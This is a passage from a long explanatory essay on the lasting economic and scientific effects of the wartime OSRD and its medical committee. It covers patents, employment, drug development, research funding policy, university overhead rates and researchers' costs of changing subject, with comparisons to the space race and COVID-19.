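They also compared American and foreign inventors who filed in the United States, which avoids differences between national patent systems. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting by Americans grew nearly 80 percent more than patenting by foreigners. Both results were estimated in logarithms. If Gross and Sampat read the estimates directly as percentages, as they did elsewhere, the true gaps are about 65 and 120 percent.

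The comparison between countries is better evidence of a national effect than the comparison between counties, because a company that moved from Chicago to Boston would not change the American total. It also accounts for any general decline in British or French patenting, because it compares fields within each country.

But comparing fields has a similar relocation problem. If American inventors had simply moved from chemistry to electronics, patenting in electronics would have risen faster than in other fields with no increase in the total. Gross and Sampat describe the result as a permanent change in the direction of American innovation, which is a more cautious claim than that Americans invented more overall.

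The foreign comparison cannot isolate OSRD's effect either. The US military spent heavily on electronics during the Cold War, and the tests for government funding in individual clusters do not remove that spending from the national comparison. Britain also had a large wartime radar programme of its own. But British and French inventors could learn from American technology, and if that raised their patenting, the gap between the countries would understate OSRD's total effect.

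Even a clear national increase in patents would not show how much better off people were, because a patent count does not measure what an invention was worth to its users or what the researchers could have done instead.

### Jobs and new firms

Gross and Sampat used 1980 US Census Bureau data to count workers in electrical and electronic manufacturing, where OSRD's effect on patents was strongest. They matched industries to types of patent and found that employment in an industry was roughly 90 percent higher in counties with OSRD patents linked to that industry than in counties with none.

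The study has only one year of data, so it could not check whether these counties already had more electrical jobs before the war. It advises caution for that reason, but points out that industries such as electronic components hardly existed before 1940. It also cannot distinguish new jobs from jobs that would otherwise have been in another county.

The size of the estimate is even less certain because of how zeros were handled, as many counties had no workers in a given industry. Instead of the logarithm, the estimate uses the inverse hyperbolic sine, which for a number *y* is ln(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)). It behaves like a logarithm when *y* is large and equals zero when *y* is zero.

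However, an increase from zero cannot be expressed as a percentage. On this scale, going from 0 to 50 workers counts as 4.6, while going from 50 to 100 counts as 0.7. If the scale used hours instead, at 2,000 a year per worker, the first increase would count as 12.2 and the second would still count as 0.7.

Chen and Roth (2022) prove in *Logs with zeros?* that if a programme changes how often the outcome is zero, this transformation can produce an estimated effect of any size, depending on the outcome's units. They re-estimated results from papers in the *American Economic Review* that used the transformation. In half of those papers, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100 percent.

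Their analysis also implies that multiplying the outcome by a number *a* changes the estimate by about ln(*a*) times the programme's effect on the chance of a non-zero outcome. In an example on a World Bank blog, the programme raised that chance by 0.195. Multiplying the outcome by 100 should therefore have added about ln(100) × 0.195, or 0.9, to the estimate, which rose from 1.248 to 2.15.

If OSRD's research made a county 10 percentage points more likely to have any jobs in an industry, measuring employment in hours instead of workers would raise Gross and Sampat's estimate from 0.9 to nearly 1.7 with no change in the economy. Their finding that employment was higher in these counties is believable, but the 90 percent figure is not a reliable measure of how much higher.

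The same transformation, the inverse hyperbolic sine, causes a worse problem when they estimate the effect of a larger OSRD programme. They report that doubling the OSRD rate was associated with more than twice the employment. But the transformation behaves like a logarithm only for large numbers, and the OSRD rate is a share between 0 and 1. If they entered a rate of 5 percent as 0.05, doubling it to 0.10 would raise predicted employment by only about 6 percent. If they entered it as 5, doubling it would more than double predicted employment. They define the rate as a fraction, which suggests the smaller effect is correct, though the table gives no units. The estimate also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance once they controlled for other employment in the county.

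An earlier draft, which the NBER summarized in 2020, associated a doubling of OSRD patents with 60 to 65 percent higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s. That draft measured OSRD's activity differently, so the two figures can't be used to check each other, and the size of the effect on jobs remains unclear.

Chen and Roth recommend other methods for data with zeros, such as Poisson regression, which in many cases can estimate the percentage effect on the average outcome. Another option is to estimate separately the effects on whether a county had any jobs in an industry and on how many it had. Either would make the employment results easier to interpret.

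Gross and Sampat used a 1980 business directory that listed each company's founding year to count new firms by decade from the 1920s. Counties with OSRD patents had more new electrical and electronics firms than other counties, and the difference grew in every decade from the 1940s to the 1970s. By the 1970s it was 1.4 on the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, about the same as a county going from no new firms in an industry to two.

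A small difference had already appeared in the 1930s, so these counties may have been slightly ahead before the war. The directory listed only companies that still existed in 1980, at their 1980 addresses. If young firms survived longer in OSRD's counties, or moved there after they had grown, the directory would overstate how many had started there.

### Wartime factories and the space race

Studies of other programmes help show which parts of this pattern are unusual. Garin and Rothbaum (2025), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, examined the large wartime factories that the government built outside the main industrial centres. Private companies would not pay for plants in places with doubtful postwar prospects, so the government did.

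In the working-paper version, Garin and Rothbaum (2024) compared 90 counties that received a large plant with 1,400 that did not. After allowing for population and the share of people on farms, they found no significant differences between the two groups before the war. By 1970 the counties with plants had 30 percent more manufacturing jobs, 20 percent more people, and median family incomes 7 to 8 percent higher.

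The benefits reached people who already lived there. Men born in these counties in the 18 years before the war later earned 2.5 percent more than men born in the comparison counties, or about $1,200 more a year in 2020 dollars. Sons of poorer families gained the most.

The factories provide stronger evidence of cause than OSRD does, because the counties compared had similar levels of income and industry as well as similar trends. For decades, most of the extra manufacturing jobs were probably in the new plant itself, and other manufacturers were slow to arrive, whereas heavily funded research clusters gained patents from many different firms.

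Garin and Rothbaum do not claim that the whole country gained. If the government had not built the plants, private companies might have built others in the big cities after the war. Moving a factory raises national income only if the place that gets it benefits more than another place would have. The same condition applies to research that moved to OSRD's clusters.

The space race is a closer comparison, because NASA also paid private contractors to develop technology for an urgent national goal. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied the space race's effect on manufacturing. Because places with growing industries might have attracted NASA's money anyway, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to decide which technologies the race required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the counties and industries that already had the relevant skills,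 and compared growth there with growth elsewhere from 1947 to 1992.

In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the paper, Kantor says that employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by about 35 to 50 percent. But the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and there was little evidence of higher productivity. The published estimate is about 30 cents of extra output for each dollar NASA spent, compared with $1.60 in the 2023 draft by Kantor and Whalley.

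Kantor and Whalley also tested for relocation. Inventors moved towards places with space industries, but too few moved to make the national gain noticeably smaller than the local gain. Gross and Sampat have no similar test for OSRD.

Kantor thinks the space race had few wider benefits because engineers mostly combined existing ideas. OSRD, by contrast, pushed most of its technologies well beyond the existing frontier, according to Gross and Sampat, which may help explain why patenting spread to related fields in the same county. But Gross and Sampat measured patents, while Kantor measured factory output, and a programme can lead to many more inventions without making the average factory more productive. OSRD's effect on the economy may therefore also have been much smaller than its effect on patents.

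### National productivity

Studies of the whole economy avoid the problem of relocation but can draw on few independent events. The economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied large postwar changes in federal research budgets. They found that business productivity rose some years after the government increased spending on nondefence research, and found weaker evidence of a gain from defence research. Their data start after OSRD closed, so the findings are only indirect evidence about it. If anything, they are a reason for caution about a national gain from OSRD, because nearly all its projects were military.

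The economic historian Alexander Field argues that mobilization as a whole hurt productivity in American manufacturing. Factories had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products and cope with shortages of materials, and much of what they learned about building weapons was of little use once the orders stopped.

In the counties that Garin and Rothbaum studied, output per manufacturing worker rose about 10 percent compared with similar counties. This shows that some wartime plants did well, but it cannot refute Field, because those counties could have gained while the national average fell. Garin and Rothbaum write that economic historians still debate the effect on national output.

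Field's argument is mainly about war production, which cost far more than OSRD's research. Even if he is right, the research could have benefited the economy. But the same mobilized factories made OSRD's devices for the armed forces, and no study has separated the long-run value of the research from the cost of the mobilization.

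## What did the war change in industry, medicine and research funding?

OSRD's influence is easier to trace in electronics, which gained from the radar programme, and in medicine than in national productivity figures, which cannot show how a single industry or profession changed. Patent counts barely measure the effects on medicine. The war also changed how the US government pays for research, although the agencies that followed OSRD adopted only some of its methods.

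### Radar and the electronics industry

The Radiation Laboratory closed on the last day of 1945. According to doc.surf's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, an online encyclopedia article, the lab's work passed to industry, to new laboratories inside MIT and, in 1951, to the Lincoln Laboratory. Its alumni and inventions helped create the technology companies along Route 128, the highway around Boston. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory at Caltech and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, which developed the proximity fuze, both still operate.

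The radar staff also published much of what they had learned. Roosevelt had told every federal agency to write a history of its war work, but OSRD's leaders thought a chronology alone would be little help to later researchers, so they also issued technical reports and monographs. The 28-volume Radiation Laboratory Series gave any engineer access to results that had been secret. These publications may help explain the later growth in the patent data, since neither the laboratory's former staff nor citations of OSRD's patents account for much of it.

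Gross and Sampat credit the coordinated wartime programmes with laying the foundations of new industries. They cite a 2023 study by Gross and Maria Roche, *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries*, and work by Steven Klepper, who in other work traced the growth of high-technology clusters to spin-offs from an industry's pioneers. Some of the researchers gathered at the central laboratories stayed in the area after the war, and others left. Comparisons between heavily and lightly funded counties can miss the effect of those who left, because any inventions they made in lightly funded counties would narrow the measured gap.

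Manufacturers also gained skills because their engineers had worked beside the laboratory's researchers. But the magnetron existed before the laboratory did, and companies would probably have built microwave equipment eventually without the laboratory. Nobody knows how many years it saved them, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the postwar industry.

### Medical research after CMR

In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) ask whether the medical programme also had lasting effects. They begin by comparing soldiers' deaths from disease in the two world wars. Infectious diseases killed about 10.4 of every 1,000 American soldiers a year in the First World War and 0.15 in the Second. The death rate among soldiers admitted to hospital with pneumonia fell from 24 percent to 0.4 percent, while the rate for cancer, which CMR did not study, fell only from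 20 to 18 percent.

CMR deserves only part of the credit. The 1918 influenza pandemic made the First World War unusually deadly, and sulfa drugs came into use before CMR existed. Gross and Sampat add that soldiers fought in different places in the two wars and that doctors' methods of diagnosis had changed.

To study the years after the war, Gross and Sampat collected records of 590 CMR contracts, worth about $21 million at the time. They matched these contracts to later research using the National Library of Medicine's Medical Subject Headings, almost 30,000 standard terms for indexing medical papers. The library's software assigned terms to each contract and to 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970. Gross and Sampat then compared subjects that had at least one CMR contract with subjects that had none, using the same kind of regression as for patents.

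The clearest effect was on newer subjects, those with fewer papers than the median before 1940. Before the war, papers on CMR's newer subjects had increased little faster than papers on others. They then rose sharply and, relative to other subjects, stayed 50 to 100 percent above their prewar level through 1970. Papers on penicillin rose from none a year to about 450 at the wartime peak, then settled at around 150. Malaria drugs were an exception because interest in them faded after the war.

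The evidence for established subjects is much weaker. The established subjects that CMR chose were already growing faster than others before the war, mainly because of drug research, and by 1970 their advantage had shrunk to its 1940 level. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* reports a remaining advantage of just under 20 percent, compared with about 60 percent for newer subjects. The regression measures change since 1930, so most of that 20 percent probably predates CMR.

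These estimates use the inverse hyperbolic sine, which can give misleading percentages when the data contain many zeros, and many newer subjects must have had years with no papers. Gross and Sampat report that ordinary logarithms give estimates of similar size that are less precise. This is some reassurance about subjects that already had papers, but it doesn't cover years with none, which logarithms leave out.

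War might also have drawn researchers to military medicine without CMR. To test this, the two economists looked at research on the medical problems of the First World War, when the government had no comparable programme, and found little sign that the war had increased it. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States fought for only about a year and a half and had far less research capacity then. Their main results also held when they controlled for whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later funded a subject.

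### Did applied research lead to basic research?

CMR paid mostly for applied work, but Gross and Sampat found that basic research on its newer subjects grew 40 to 50 percent more than on other subjects, while clinical research grew 25 to 30 percent more. By contrast, many policymakers have assumed what economists call the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products. Under that model, CMR's lasting effects should appear mainly in clinical research.

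The two kinds of research were separated using two commercial indexes from 1973, one covering the life sciences and the other clinical practice. Other methods gave different estimates of the two effects, so it is safer to conclude that both kinds of research grew than that basic research grew more.

Some of CMR's applied projects also helped basic research. The military needed blood substitutes for wounded soldiers, so researchers at Harvard Medical School worked out how to separate plasma into its components and ran a pilot plant to do it in quantity. After the war, scientists used the same techniques to study what each component did. Another CMR project supplied bovine ribonuclease A, a protein that became an important model for biochemists.

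Papers from CMR's contracts were also cited unusually often. After adjusting for subject, about one in five was among the most-cited 10 percent of its year. However, CMR had recruited many well-known scientists, whose papers tend to attract citations whoever funds them.

Gross and Sampat also listed the five leading new subjects for each year from 1939 to 1946, and CMR had supported 18 of the 40. The largest by far was the antibiotic streptomycin, with 4,685 papers over the next ten years. But seven of the 18 first appeared in 1939 or 1940, before CMR existed, so CMR cannot have created all 18.

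### Drug companies and doctors

Pfizer changed more than most of the companies in the penicillin programme. It had been a chemical supplier for nearly a century and had no experience of developing drugs. During the war it became the US Army's largest supplier of penicillin. Afterwards it looked for other antibiotics and hired biologists and fungus specialists, and later organic chemists.

To see whether other companies followed a similar path, Gross and Sampat used a published list of 1,010 drugs that 126 companies introduced in the United States between 1940 and 1975. They compared drug categories that CMR had supported with other categories. They also compared companies that had worked for CMR or the War Production Board with other drug companies. The table shows the extra new drugs per year, relative to 1940–45.

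| Period | Per CMR-supported category | Per wartime contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 0.5 (not significant) | 0.4 |
| 1951–55 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1956–60 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1961–65 | 0.5 (weak evidence) | 0.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.4 (not significant) | 0.1 (not significant) |

These differences are large, since the average category gained only 0.8 new drugs a year and the average company introduced 0.3. Leaving out drugs against infections made the estimates for the 1950s only somewhat smaller, so antibiotics do not explain all of the growth. But the gains had mostly disappeared by the late 1960s.

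The list of drugs starts in 1940, so it cannot show whether the contractors were already ahead. The baseline is also poor, because many contractors were busy with war work in 1940–45, and the war may have delayed some of the drugs they introduced in the 1950s. The War Production Board had also picked companies for their experience and the quality of their staff, so they might have done well anyway.

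Patents provide a better test because the data go back to 1930. Gross and Sampat separated drug patents that cited scientific literature from those that did not. Before the war, the contractors had not been moving towards science-based patents any faster than other companies. During and after the war, their science-based patents grew much more than those of other companies, and the difference lasted until 1970. Their other patents did not grow unusually fast.

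The economists think the effects lasted because the war left companies with methods and skills they could reuse. They cite the historian Basil Achilladelis, who writes that every company in CMR's steroid project introduced corticosteroid drugs in the 1950s. Vaccine makers had to adopt new production methods for the war, and the historian Kendall Hoyt found that this gave them an advantage afterwards.

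New knowledge took longer to reach doctors. Gross and Sampat compared successive editions of two standard references, the *Cecil Textbook of Medicine* and the *Merck Manual*. The 1947 *Cecil* gave CMR's subjects no significant extra coverage, but by the early 1950s their coverage had grown 20 to 30 percent more than that of other subjects in *Cecil* and 10 to 20 percent more in *Merck*. Textbooks show what doctors could have learned, not necessarily how they treated patients.

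Gross and Sampat issued the paper in February 2025 without peer review, and Sampat's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still listed it as work in progress in May 2026. In the abstract on the NBER website, they leave out the February version's challenge to the linear model and emphasize the growing ties between companies, universities and the government.

### Kilgore and Bush

Before the war ended, there was broad agreement that the government should keep paying for university research. The first proposals came from one of OSRD's critics, Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia. He objected that OSRD's money went mostly to big companies and a few universities, with little role for small businesses and independent inventors. He also disliked the contracts that let companies keep their patents. He thought these policies had slowed wartime technology and concentrated the benefits of public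 money.

Kilgore introduced a series of bills, ending in 1944 with a plan for a "National Science Foundation". The foundation would have paid for basic and applied research on social and economic problems and spread the money widely among regions and institutions. The public would have owned the resulting patents, and researchers would have been politically accountable.

In the same year Roosevelt asked Bush to draw lessons from OSRD for peacetime. Bush's report, *Science, The Endless Frontier*, reached President Truman in 1945 and was in many ways a reply to Kilgore. Like Kilgore, Bush wanted a single agency, but he wanted it to be run by scientists and to support basic research by the best people and institutions. He argued that private companies would invest too little in basic research, and that working scientists could choose projects better than officials. Patents and tax policy would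 encourage companies to turn the results into products.

Both men could point to evidence from the war. MIT and Caltech received about 40 percent of OSRD's contract money, which supports Kilgore's complaint about concentration. But several companies refused to sign contracts until OSRD let them keep their patents, so public ownership of patents might have driven some contractors away. Kilgore's claim that OSRD's policies slowed technology is harder to judge, because no comparable programme ran on his principles.

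Bush was right that OSRD had depended on earlier science. But later evidence on CMR suggests that applied research can also raise new questions for basic research, which weakens the case for leaving most applied work to companies.

Bush wanted to keep oddly little of OSRD. It had chosen its own problems, paid for development and sent scientists to help troops use the results, but his peacetime plan centred on none of these. Shortly after the war he called OSRD a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", yet Gross and Sampat, in their study of OSRD as a model for crises, observe that he drew no specific lessons from it for other large research problems.

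### How other agencies replaced OSRD

OSRD was a wartime agency, and Bush proposed replacing it in peacetime instead of extending it. Politicians argued over the replacement for five years. Truman insisted on a politically appointed director, while Kilgore and other liberals wanted to spread the money more evenly.

OSRD's remaining contracts needed new sponsors before Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. Many went to the Office of Naval Research, the Atomic Energy Commission and NIH, each of which had its own mission and rules. By then, these agencies already paid for much of the research that Bush and Kilgore had wanted one body to support. Scientists ran the new foundation and it concentrated on basic research, as Bush had hoped, but its budget was small, and the historian Daniel Kevles called it a "puny partner".

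Kilgore did not get what he wanted either, because federal research money stayed concentrated in a few places for decades. Congress has tried several times to spread it more widely, but opponents have usually argued, as Bush did, that it should go to the researchers whom other scientists judge best.

NIH inherited the most from OSRD's medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research (CMR). The Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, took over more than forty open CMR contracts, which became the core of NIH's programme for funding outside research. Azoulay and colleagues report that absorbing these contracts tripled NIH's budget. NIH also copied the wartime system of peer review. In 1946 a wartime panel on penicillin became NIH's Syphilis Study Section, the first of more than 250 committees of outside scientists that now judge grant applications.

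But NIH let researchers choose their own subjects. Cassius Van Slyke, who led the new programme, said in 1962 that wartime needs had justified orders such as "thou shalt concern yourself with the making of anti-malarial", but that NIH did not work that way. NIH also left others to do most of the work of turning discoveries into treatments. Congress has since created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health to fund more targeted work. Gross and Sampat think their results support more experiments of this kind, though they cannot say whether a new CMR would do as well today.

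### Overhead after OSRD

The agencies that followed OSRD also had to decide how much overhead to pay universities. In 1947 the Office of Naval Research kept OSRD's aim that universities should neither gain nor lose money, but it calculated a separate rate for each university from that university's accounts. NIH saw its grants as aid for scientists' own projects, not as payment for research the government was buying, and paid a flat overhead rate of 8 percent.

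Universities complained that the NIH rate forced them to take money from teaching. NIH raised its limit to 15 percent in 1958 and 20 percent in 1963, over the objections of people who wanted every dollar to go directly to research. Mary Lasker, who had helped NIH win its larger budgets, worried that the first increase meant "throwing away 7 percent of the money". Congress removed the limit in 1966, and since then each institution has negotiated its own rate with the government.

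A university calculates its overhead rate by dividing its research overhead by its direct research costs, excluding some direct costs such as expensive equipment. Suppose it has $100 million of direct costs that count, $30 million of administrative overhead and $28 million of overhead for buildings and other facilities. The government caps the administrative part at 26 percent, so the negotiated rate is 26 + 28 = 54 percent. On a grant with $1 million of direct costs, including $200,000 of equipment that does not count, the university receives 54 percent of $800,000, or $432,000, for overhead. The effective rate on all direct costs is about 43 percent.

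Azoulay and colleagues found a similar gap across more than 350 institutions, where negotiated rates averaged 58 percent and effective rates 42 percent. The median negotiated rate has risen from about 43 to 56 percent over the past 40 years, but the effective rate has stayed between 35 and 45 percent at most of the universities in their data. Critics who quote negotiated rates therefore overstate both what NIH pays and how fast it has grown.

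The 26 percent cap followed a 1991 scandal in which Stanford had included an antique commode and depreciation on a yacht in its administrative costs. Stanford's president resigned. Economists have also worried that the system rewards universities for putting up more buildings than they need, since the government helps pay for them.

In February 2025 NIH proposed a flat indirect cost rate of 15 percent for every institution. At the average effective rate, $1 million of direct costs brings in $1.42 million. At 15 percent it would bring in $1.15 million, or 19 percent less. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, an Institute for Progress policy brief that Azoulay and colleagues adapted from their paper, estimates a cut of 15 to 20 percent for most institutions. They expect at least a dozen institutions to lose over $100 million a year each, with the largest losses at universities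 whose research has contributed most to patents and new drugs.

Gross (*U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world. Here's how it got started*, Harvard Gazette, 2025) traces the partnership between government and universities to the urgent demands of World War II. OSRD's 50 percent overhead rate does not show what the right rate is today, because it applied only to salaries. If salaries were half of a project's direct costs, the rate was equivalent to 25 percent of all direct costs, which is more than NIH has proposed but less than it now pays.

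Azoulay and colleagues also consider reforms such as a flat rate of 40 to 50 percent, separate grants for infrastructure, and charging every cost directly to a project. They conclude that none is best in every respect. A flat rate is easy to administer, but it pays some institutions more than their costs and others less, as OSRD's auditors had discovered. Negotiated rates follow costs more closely but require expensive studies and audits.

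The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation attempted similar cuts, and opponents challenged all three agencies in court. In *Massachusetts v. NIH*, the plaintiffs won in the lower court and the government appealed to the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. In June 2025 Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, who all work at universities that could lose money, joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs in that appeal.

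## How readily do researchers change subject today?

OSRD moved thousands of researchers onto unfamiliar problems within about two years. In 2021, Gross and Sampat still listed as an open question how readily researchers can make such a move at short notice in a crisis. Economists have partly answered it by measuring how much money it takes to draw scientists to a new topic and how well their work does after they switch.

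### The price of a new topic

NIH lets most applicants choose their own subjects, but it also issues calls for research on topics it names. A typical call offers $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours or treatment for opioid abuse. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses these calls to estimate what it costs to get a scientist to change direction.

Myers first measured how far each call was from each scientist's earlier work. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to score how similar the scientist's publications were to the call's aims. Rare topics count for more, so two documents that both discuss Zika score higher than two that both discuss cells. He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. Applying to a distant call means giving up familiar work, so he could infer how much scientists value keeping their subject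 from the sums that persuade them to change it. He also allowed for the number of likely rivals, since a crowded call is worth less to each applicant.

Expected funding had to quadruple to shift a scientist's next project by one standard deviation, a modest change given how much projects usually vary. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV. The virologist would need four times the expected funding to choose the SIV vaccine over the dengue trial, although both projects are vaccine research on the same animals.

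The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. If that quadruples funding, the total rises from about $333,000 to $1.33 million a year.

Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A one-in-five chance of $500,000 is worth $100,000 on average. A funder could quadruple that by offering $2 million at the same odds, or by raising the odds to four in five. OSRD's contractors did not face this uncertainty about funding once they had a letter of intent, which may be one reason they started work so readily.

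Persuading scientists to make larger changes takes more money. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to accept a 30 percent change in their research that they would not otherwise have chosen. That is more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Changes of that size are common in his data, so many scientists presumably make them for their own reasons.

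Money mattered much less than how close a scientist's work already was to the subject of a funding call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call affected a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Calls therefore mostly attract people who already work on closely related subjects.

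Changing subject can be expensive because a single laboratory instrument can cost more than $100,000. Specialized knowledge and a preference for certain kinds of work also discourage researchers from switching, though these effects are harder to express in dollars. Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let a laboratory change its focus.

The estimates may be too high for a crisis. NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, on topics that scientists have tended to avoid. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, but its requests tend to favour promising subjects, which would push the estimates down. An emergency might make a subject attractive without extra money, and the NIH calls are a poor guide to how often that happens.

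Myers also tested whether the grants changed what the winners studied. NIH judges applications in panels organized by scientific field but funds them through institutes organized by disease. Two equally good applications can therefore have different chances if one institute has less money that year. Comparing such applicants, he found that winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

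Targeted research may still be good value. In the 2018 draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the same. In the published version, he thought the extra cost of targeted research might be more than offset because more productive scientists pursued the grants.

### The pivot penalty

Myers's results give little evidence about the quality of the work researchers do when they move far from their usual subjects. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, using 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.8 million US patents. *Nature* published the study in 2025 as *The Pivot Penalty in Research*.

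They call a researcher's move away from earlier work a pivot, and measure its size by the journals the researcher cites. For each paper they count the references to each journal, and do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. The size of the pivot is:

Φ = 1 − (N · P) / (|N| × |P|)

N is the list of journal counts for the new paper, and P is the list for the earlier papers. N · P multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results. |N| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in N, and |P| is the same for P. A score of 0 means the author drew on the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 means every journal was new.

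Suppose a chemist's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, so |P| is 50. Her new paper cites journal A three times and journal C, which is new to her, four times, so |N| is 5. N · P is 3 × 30 = 90, and the pivot is 1 − 90/(50 × 5) = 0.64. The median pivot for 2020 papers not about COVID-19 was 0.60, so an ordinary paper moves about this far. For patents, Hill and colleagues used the technology codes of the patents each one cited, instead of journals.

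They then counted how many papers and patents were hits, meaning that they were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year.

| Work compared | Hit rate, smallest pivots | Hit rate, largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Papers by the same researcher, if 5% are normally hits | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| All patents | 8.0% | 3.8% |

At the rates in the first row, a funder would need about 135 papers with the smallest pivots, or 455 with the largest, to expect ten hits. The second row compares each researcher's papers with their other work, which removes lasting differences in ability. About three-quarters of the gap remains, so weaker researchers pivoting more often does not explain most of the penalty.

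Larger pivots were associated with fewer hits in 93 percent of the 154 scientific fields, and the penalty grew over the study's five decades in 88 percent of fields. Papers with large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1 percent and the top 0.1 percent, which is evidence against the hope some researchers have that outsiders will make rare breakthroughs that compensate for many failures.

Reputation explains part of the penalty, because readers may ignore a newcomer. When Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same researcher had published in the same journal, the penalty was about 28 percent less steep. The penalty also appeared among people with no stake in academic reputations. In their patents, inventors were 43 percent less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots. Judging by companies' share prices, patents with the largest pivots were worth 29 percent less than those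 with the smallest.

Missing expertise is the more convincing explanation. Papers with large pivots tended to combine ideas in unusual ways but drew little on the combinations that specialists already relied on. The growth of the penalty also fits this explanation, since researchers have had to specialize more narrowly as knowledge has accumulated.

These are still correlations. Researchers might change subject because their old work is going badly, and then do badly in the new subject for the same reason. To reduce this problem, Hill and colleagues studied events that forced or tempted researchers to change subject, including discoveries that earlier research in a field was unreliable. Researchers made unusually large pivots after these events, and the penalty remained.

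The three-year window limits what the study can show about long programmes. If a physicist moves into biology and stays there, after about three years their new papers are compared only with their earlier biology papers, so they no longer count as large pivots. The study therefore measures the penalty for moving, but cannot show whether it persists long after the move.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for changing field as early as admission to doctoral programmes. It also has suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field reduces this penalty by about three-quarters. Students who changed field and enrolled were less likely to graduate than those who hadn't changed, and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

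Researchers may nonetheless be moving further from their past work than they used to. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that the average pivot among senior authors rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while junior authors' pivots hardly changed. Language models spread over the same years and could make unfamiliar literature easier to read, but many other things changed too. Larger pivots would not mean that the penalty for pivoting had shrunk.

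### The COVID-19 response

The COVID-19 pandemic is the nearest modern test of a sudden move by researchers to one urgent problem. Many changed subject without waiting for funding on the scale Myers estimated. Hill and colleagues found a median pivot score of 0.82 for COVID-19 papers in 2020, compared with 0.60 for other papers. The score may exaggerate how far some researchers moved. An economist who studied lockdowns with familiar methods would have received a high score for citing medical journals for the first time.

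The penalty for changing subject remained severe in COVID-19 research, even though the subject was new to everyone and the need was obvious. The urgency led researchers to switch to it but did not give them the expertise of specialists.

The US government's main effort was Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020 to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. It resembled OSRD in some ways. Senior officials chose the goal, concentrated billions of dollars on a handful of companies, and backed several types of vaccine at once. They also paid for manufacturing before trials had shown which vaccines worked.

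Gross and Sampat explain that paying early can make sense because an unused factory wastes the money spent building it, but more people die the longer a delay lasts. Spending too much is therefore usually a smaller mistake than spending too little. The armed services took a similar risk when they ordered proximity fuzes before the design was reliable. Gross and Sampat add that economists cannot yet use models of innovation to determine how much capacity to build, or for how many unproven products.

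Patents caused less delay during the Covid-19 pandemic than they had in 1940. Contractors have usually kept the patents on federally funded inventions since the 1980s, so the government did not need to devise new terms. It now normally gets a free licence covering all its uses, which the NDRC had sought without success. Even so, Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal research money and sold the government doses in advance, much as companies in the penicillin synthesis programme had preferred to pay for their own research.

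The rest of the research was less centralized than OSRD's. NIH normally takes most of a year to award a grant after receiving an application, which is too slow for an epidemic that can double within days. Private funders tried to fill the gap. Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped to start in April 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours, whereas the NDRC had needed up to a week. It is hard to tell how much research Fast Grants made possible, because the scientists most eager to work on COVID-19 were also the most likely to apply.

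Earlier outbreaks had not produced a more focused system. When Zika spread in 2016, Congress asked for research on it, and an NIH call included a Zika vaccine, but Myers notes that the call also covered a long list of other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

Gross and Sampat accept that the vaccine programme achieved its aims, but think the country might have done better with a single agency like OSRD. The pandemic raised dozens of research problems at once, and a central agency could have managed a wider range of projects and connected the separate efforts. OSRD's penicillin programme, which ran hospital trials alongside the search for ways to make the drug, illustrates this approach.

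Gross and Sampat themselves raise several good reasons to doubt the argument. The US research system is far more developed than it was in 1940, so the response may have been decentralized simply because expertise was. Political divisions would also have made a central agency harder to run.

OSRD's own history raises two further objections. Bush kept its scope narrow and turned down problems that other people thought important, so a modern version might also have concentrated on vaccines. OSRD also had nearly a year and a half to organize before the United States entered the war, while the government had only weeks to prepare for COVID-19. An agency created in March 2020 would probably have been too late, so a permanent standby agency is a better proposal than a new OSRD in each emergency. Gross and Sampat know of no such agency today.

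The pivot penalty is another difficulty with a wider portfolio, which needs more researchers. The extra ones would probably have had to come from more distant fields. How much that would have mattered depends on the problem, since testing existing drugs takes less new expertise than designing new ones.

### Why could physicists lead the radar work?

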